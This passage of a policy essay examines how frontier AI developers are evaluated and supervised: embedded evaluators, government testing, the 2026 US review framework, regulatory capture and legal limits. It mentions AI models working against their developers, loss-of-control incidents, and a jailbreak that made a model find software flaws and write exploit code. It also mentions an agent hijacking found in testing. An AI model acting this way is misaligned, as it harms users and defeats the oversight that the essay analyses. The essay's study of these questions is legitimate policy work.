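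Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

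These details would matter in the case of the borrowed password. The engineer left her note in a team chat channel, which none of OpenAI's assessors could read. She might approach someone from Apollo herself. But if she was not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo would have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, and many employees would probably say nothing.

Recent events may make them even more cautious. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the groups investigating the Hugging Face breach. He says that OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

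### Government testers and the White House accord

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also test models by agreement with developers. They mostly examine models and safeguards, not how the company is run. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI's specialists combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. A fixed test would probably have missed this attack because it would have ended once the flaws seemed useless.

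Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* likewise credits the two bodies with materially improving the security of the company's systems.

The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 in 2026 shows the limits of such agreements. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a way round the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for hacking. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own tests showed they now worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A company has no duty to follow these testers' advice, although the US government has delayed models by other means.

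The White House has endorsed outside evaluation without making it compulsory. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
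3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It does not specify how the outside reviews should work, so each company can decide whom to invite and what to show them. OpenAI presented its four agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work on whether safeguards would detect a disloyal model probably comes closest to fulfilling the third layer.

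### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to the inspectors regulators station permanently at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Some security specialists think the comparison is too generous. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading, though he would still rather have them there. The New York Fed had an average of 21 people per company, including risk specialists, and they could learn from decades of earlier examinations.

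Even 60 people from METR would lack a bank examiner's powers. They could not order a change, halt a training run or demand a document that Anthropic's agreement excludes. If Anthropic ignored a warning from them, METR could publish the warning but would then have to rely on customers, employees or governments to respond.

OpenAI's recent history shows why it matters who can compel disclosure. METR and Redwood had to notice gaps in the transcripts and ask for the rest, while California's attorney general could serve a subpoena. When the state sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI may have volunteered some of these incidents, since it had already disclosed others.

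Developers can also stop inviting an evaluator, which gives even an honest one a reason to be gentle in what it publishes. Suppose a minor but embarrassing finding is worth 1 unit to the public, but publishing it adds a 5 per cent chance that the company will end access worth 50. The expected loss is 2.5 units, more than the finding is worth, so an evaluator who cares only about the public interest would leave it out. A bank supervisor can publish or act on a small finding without risking her access, because the bank cannot send her away. The bank also has a reason to be open with her, since it will have to keep dealing with her.

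Money does not seem to be METR's main constraint. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to fund the 105 supervisors in the earlier cost estimate for about 20 months. It also reported strong interest from job candidates.

Keeping enough specialists independent may be harder, because developers want the same people. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, covering five developers with teams of six would take 30 people with rare skills.

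Such a bar would protect trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes attackers reached no sensitive information. But the bar would also make it harder to compare companies, because nobody would see two of them from the inside at once.

Evaluators currently have no common method for such comparisons. METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic with the company's own index of test scores, and has published no equivalent figure for OpenAI. Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models might work against the company, but is not doing the same study at Google. If Apollo finds a serious weakness, officials will not know whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals or only looks worse because it allowed the study.

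## Keeping discretion lawful and independent

If officials knew which developer was least prepared, they could act against only that developer. They could use the same discretion to punish a company the president disliked, or to go easy on one that might later hire them. The US government began using this kind of discretion over frontier models in June 2026, before Congress had passed any law governing it.

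### From a voluntary review to a secret framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, to use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would select together. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order did not define a trusted partner or set a date by which anyone else could have the model.

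Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

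Officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused, and that officials had first called without giving details and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

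The concern had some independent support. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though it was unclear whether this had influenced Commerce. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

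Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models.

By then the government had also held back a model from OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials would approve customers case by case, and wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington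 to answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the public got the model on 9 July, 13 days later.

The administration finished its review framework by the start of August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the administration briefed a handful of technology companies and told them it would not publish the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. At the end of October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

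Critics on the left and right call this licensing without published criteria. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary in name only if the government punishes companies that decline its requests. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise describes the result as involuntary preapproval. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, gave the critics some support in July when he told a congressional committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026).

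### What the episode proves

Critics think these events show what happens whenever officials can decide case by case. Commerce's actions fit that view, since it singled out one company in a private letter, gave few reasons and had no published test to apply. A developer preparing its next model could have learned little from the letter beyond the need to stay on good terms with the White House.

The government's motives are less clear. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary celebrated the controls. But officials also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later. They treated Anthropic more harshly, but its model was already on sale, so the difference does not prove a grudge. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have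 done something similar.

Supporters of supervision can answer that the government did not have what they are asking for.

| What supporters want | What the government had in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A statute written for the purpose | An export law that nobody had used to control access to an AI model |
| Expert staff | CAISI, whose specialists had tested frontier models before |
| Continuous access | Tests before the launch, but no officials working inside the company |
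| Review of decisions | No formal sign-off by other departments, and very limited review by courts |

This answer is convincing on the statute and on review, but less so on expertise. Kessler told Congress that the government made its own assessments and that this was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, either nobody asked the specialists before Commerce sent the letter, or they changed their minds, or somebody overruled them. Hiring more specialists would not fix this, but a law could require a written finding from the technical staff before anyone withdraws a model.

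Fable might also have gone offline under proper supervision. Wills would let supervisors undo a release. A careful agency with worrying reports from Amazon and the UK institute might have suspended the model while it checked them. But the agency would have shown Anthropic the evidence, and Anthropic could have appealed.

A precise rule could not have settled the dispute, because the industry has no agreed way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring them on four questions:

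1. How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can do with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
4. How easily could somebody discover it?

Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's jailbreak a low score on the first question, since other models could do the same things. The government's public statements imply that it would have given a high score. A scale would have shown both sides what they disagreed about, though it would not have removed the disagreement.

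Some of the secrecy was avoidable too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long published encryption thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government publish the abilities that trigger a review, limit how long the review can take, and let the developer release the model if time runs out. The government could still restrict the model after that, but it would have to state its legal authority and its reasons.

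The review of GPT-5.6 came closer to what supporters of supervision want. Specialists tested the model, the company's engineers answered their questions, and the restriction ended fairly quickly. But officials also approved individual customers, a power that a safety review does not need. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A supervisor worried about hackers could limit early access to a category of customers, such as organisations that defend hospitals or power grids, and let the developer check who qualifies.

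The episode is therefore strong evidence against letting the executive withdraw models under a general-purpose power with almost no review. It is much weaker evidence about supervision under a dedicated statute, which the United States has not tried for AI. Anthropic itself called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute also wants Congress to pass a framework.

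### How companies capture officials

Anthropic's complaint was that officials had been too harsh. With capture, officials are too lenient, and the public is less likely to hear about it because the company has no reason to object. Researchers have found three main ways capture happens.

Most American civil servants cannot earn a salary much above $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Suppose a supervisor earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million a year at a developer for four years, a difference of $3.2 million. If leniency raises her chance of getting that job by only 5 percentage points, its expected value to her is $160,000, even if nobody offers a bribe.

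The best evidence that such hopes affect decisions comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the extra patents seem to have been lower quality.

Other studies suggest that the prospect of a job in industry does not make regulators more lenient. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, examined lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for firms that defend companies against it. These lawyers had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. Hopes of a job did not explain the bank examiners' leniency either.

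How future job prospects affect supervisors probably depends largely on whether employers hire them for their expertise or for having been friendly to the industry. AI developers badly need experts, which should reward supervisors who find real problems. But there are about five frontier developers, so a supervisor who offends even one alienates about a fifth of the best-paid employers in her field.

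**Shared outlook.** An official who wants nothing from a company may still come to see the world as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked Columbia University professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report, based largely on interviews with staff, described excessive deference to banks and a reluctance to speak up. A 2014 survey of financial supervisors by Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan found that those who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, and that supervisors who identified with it did their jobs less well. This is a correlation, so it cannot prove that identifying with the industry caused the poorer work.

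AI supervisors would be at particular risk because the field is small and many of them would have trained or worked with the people they oversee. Some would have friends at the company and might share its belief that the world is safer if it stays ahead of its rivals.

An honest and sceptical official may still have to take the company's word for what she cannot check. The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the clearest case, since key staff at the aviation regulator did not understand the change that made the plane's software dangerous.

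The US government may be becoming dependent in the same way. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic promised to provide staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for their research, and evaluations and tools that they could use across the industry. Refusing this help would leave the testers worse off. But if officials rely on a developer's tests, computers and engineers, they are likely to share its blind spots. An agency could reduce that risk by developing at least some of its own tests and buying its own computing power.

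### Remedies and what they cost

Wills suggests several defences against capture, including rotation, cooling-off periods, examinations across companies, overlapping agencies and peer review. Researchers have tested some of these in other fields, but not in AI.

The New York Fed already rotates the heads of its teams. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied a similar rule for accountants in China in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). There, the partner in charge of a company's audit must hand over to another after a set number of years. Auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in the last year before a handover and the first year after it. The departing partners apparently took more care because they knew somebody would soon look at their work.

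An agency loses knowledge when it rotates supervisors. If a supervisor needs six months to understand a developer, she spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning, but only a tenth of a five-year one. Moving one member of each team at a time could keep some of the benefit of rotation while losing less knowledge.

Cooling-off periods stop officials from going straight to a company they have supervised. A senior American bank examiner, for example, generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Economists have studied the revolving door more than the laws that restrict it, so it is hard to say how well these laws work. In the earlier example, a one-year wait would shorten the four-year job to three years if its end date stayed the same, and leniency would still be worth $120,000.

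A longer ban would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also put off the specialists an agency most needs. The agency could pay them while they wait out the ban. If 20 of the 105 supervisors in the earlier cost estimate left each year, paying each a year's salary of $200,000 would come to $4 million, about a tenth of the programme's cost. Congress could also let the agency pay supervisors more to begin with, as it already does for several financial regulators.

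Examining several companies together makes it harder for a team to excuse the company it supervises, because colleagues can see the other companies' answers. *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-Wide Stress Test* (2023), by Christoffer Kok, Carola Müller and colleagues, studied a 2016 exercise in which supervisors tested many large European banks against the same hypothetical recession. Banks that took part later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not, and the effect was stronger where supervisors had questioned a bank more intensively. This supports close comparison, although the study did not measure capture. Such examinations take away little expertise and may add to it, since specialists see how several companies handle the same problem.

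If a company captures one agency, another with overlapping authority can still protect the public. When state and federal examiners took turns examining American banks, the tougher federal examiners pushed banks to report more bad loans. But two AI agencies would have to compete for the same few specialists, and each might end up with too few. A second agency is also a check only if it can examine the case independently or has to approve the decision. Several departments had a role in the June order, but Commerce could act against Anthropic without their formal agreement.

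**Peer review** has the best test of the five. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho described an experiment with food safety inspectors in and around Seattle. The health department chose half of its inspectors at random to visit restaurants in pairs, score them separately and discuss their differences. The paired inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time about what they had both seen. When they inspected alone again, they recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations than inspectors who had not taken part, and their results varied less between inspectors.

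The review took up staff time for about four months, but it served as training. An AI agency could copy it by having a supervisor from the team overseeing one developer spend a day each week reading another team's logs. She might ask, for example, why nobody had followed up on the borrowed password. However, AI supervisors may find it harder to settle their differences because they don't have a detailed code to argue about, as restaurant inspectors do.

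These remedies do little to stop a president who wants officials to favour or punish a company. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal are the traditional safeguards, but Congress can no longer count on them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of supposedly independent labour boards out of office while their cases continued, though it suggested the Federal Reserve was different. Written reasons and court review may give better protection, because they still work when the person in charge is not independent.

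### Companies can also capture rules

A company that cannot influence an inspector may still be able to influence the rule she enforces. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examines about 30 American regulations and almost 1,700 public comments on their drafts. Comments from businesses affected the final text, but comments from other groups had no detectable influence.

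AI developers have been involved at this stage. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften parts of the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation, and that some of the changes it wanted appeared in the text. Anthropic says it worked closely with the US government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. Just Security notes that AI developers are the only outside group the order named to help design the review framework. It also cites press reports that cutting the planned review period from 90 days to 30 was critical to winning the industry's support.

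The companies may have been right, since a developer may know that a proposed test does not work, and 30 days may be enough. But a favour written into a rule lasts until somebody changes the rule, whereas a lenient supervisor can be replaced by a stricter one next year. The main protection is still that a lenient rule also helps a company's competitors, unless it suits large companies and burdens small ones.

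When an agency drafts rules, it normally publishes a proposal and anyone can comment. Researchers can later compare the draft with the final text, which is how Yackee and Yackee found the bias. The framework of August 2026 had none of these protections. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read it. The rules might favour those companies, but nobody outside can check.

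### What American law allows

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without a statute, even though the country was at war in Korea. The June order cites no law that would let officials block a model, so the review it created had to be voluntary.

The export controls did rest on a statute, but the statute fit them poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. The rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights. Commerce had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside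 these rules.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Courts have limited power over such decisions anyway, because Congress exempted them from most of the usual law on agency procedure and judicial review. That exemption may suit urgent decisions about missile parts, but it is much harder to defend for a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users.

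**Major questions.** An agency that relied on an old or general statute to license frontier models would face an objection under the *major questions doctrine*, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding when the most valuable AI models may go on sale would probably count as such a power. The government could reply that national security is different, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine there. A statute that plainly gave an agency power to delay or withdraw models would avoid this dispute.

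**Interpreting the statute.** Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and somebody disputed the meaning of "imminent", a court would choose between the literal and the stricter reading, whatever the Secretary of Commerce thought.

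This still leaves room for supervisory discretion. The Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges would still check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion, but they tend to defer to its findings of fact. A supervisor's conclusion that a model can break into power stations would therefore carry weight in court, but her view that the law covers internal deployment would not. Congress could help by spelling out whom the law covers and what officials may do, while leaving them to judge how dangerous a model is.

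**Free speech.** The First Amendment makes licensing especially difficult if a model or its output counts as speech, which lawyers dispute. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that model weights generally express nothing, so a law may restrict them because of what they can do. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, which would mean restrictions have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

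The closest precedent is a 1990s case in which EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls that stopped a mathematician from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The case also concerned source code, which people could read and discuss, unlike the billions of numbers in a model.

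Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board had to decide quickly, and that to ban a film it had to go to court and prove its case. A judge then had to rule promptly.

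ARI's proposal would come close to meeting these conditions because an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable because it leaves the developer to start the challenge. A statute should also limit officials to considering dangerous abilities. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics before allowing its release, and no security purpose would justify that.

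Reporting rules raise a milder version of the same problem, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can force companies to say. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the date and nature of a security incident should be legally safer, since it covers facts rather than opinions on a controversial subject.

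### Procedural safeguards in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets out how the AI Office must use its powers over developers. A company can tell from the computing threshold whether a model will normally face the strictest duties, and it can argue that its model should be an exception. When the Commission demands documents or access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline.

If the AI Office asked for the log of the borrowed password, the developer would therefore know why and under which article. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before testing a model or ordering changes, which gives the developer a chance to offer a solution. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a formal decision against it, although officials can act first in an emergency. The decision must give exact reasons and explain how to appeal. The EU's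 Court of Justice can review the decision and cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Before withdrawing Fable, the Commission would have had to show that the model posed a serious risk within the meaning of the Act and tell Anthropic what the evidence was, which is much more than Commerce did. That might have taken weeks if Anthropic had contested it, and the delay would have been a serious drawback if Amazon's jailbreak had been as dangerous as American officials said. The emergency exception shortens the delay, but a commissioner could use it too often by calling too many cases urgent.

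The AI Office is not independent of politics either. Its parent body, the European Commission, also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Commissioners could stop the office from pursuing a justified case to avoid a trade dispute, and the company that benefited would have no reason to appeal.

The Act provides a partial check through a scientific panel of independent experts, who must declare their interests. The panel can send the office a formal alert about a model that it thinks poses a systemic risk. The panel cannot force the office to act, but an alert would put the warning on record. If officials did nothing and the public later learned of the alert, they would have to explain why.
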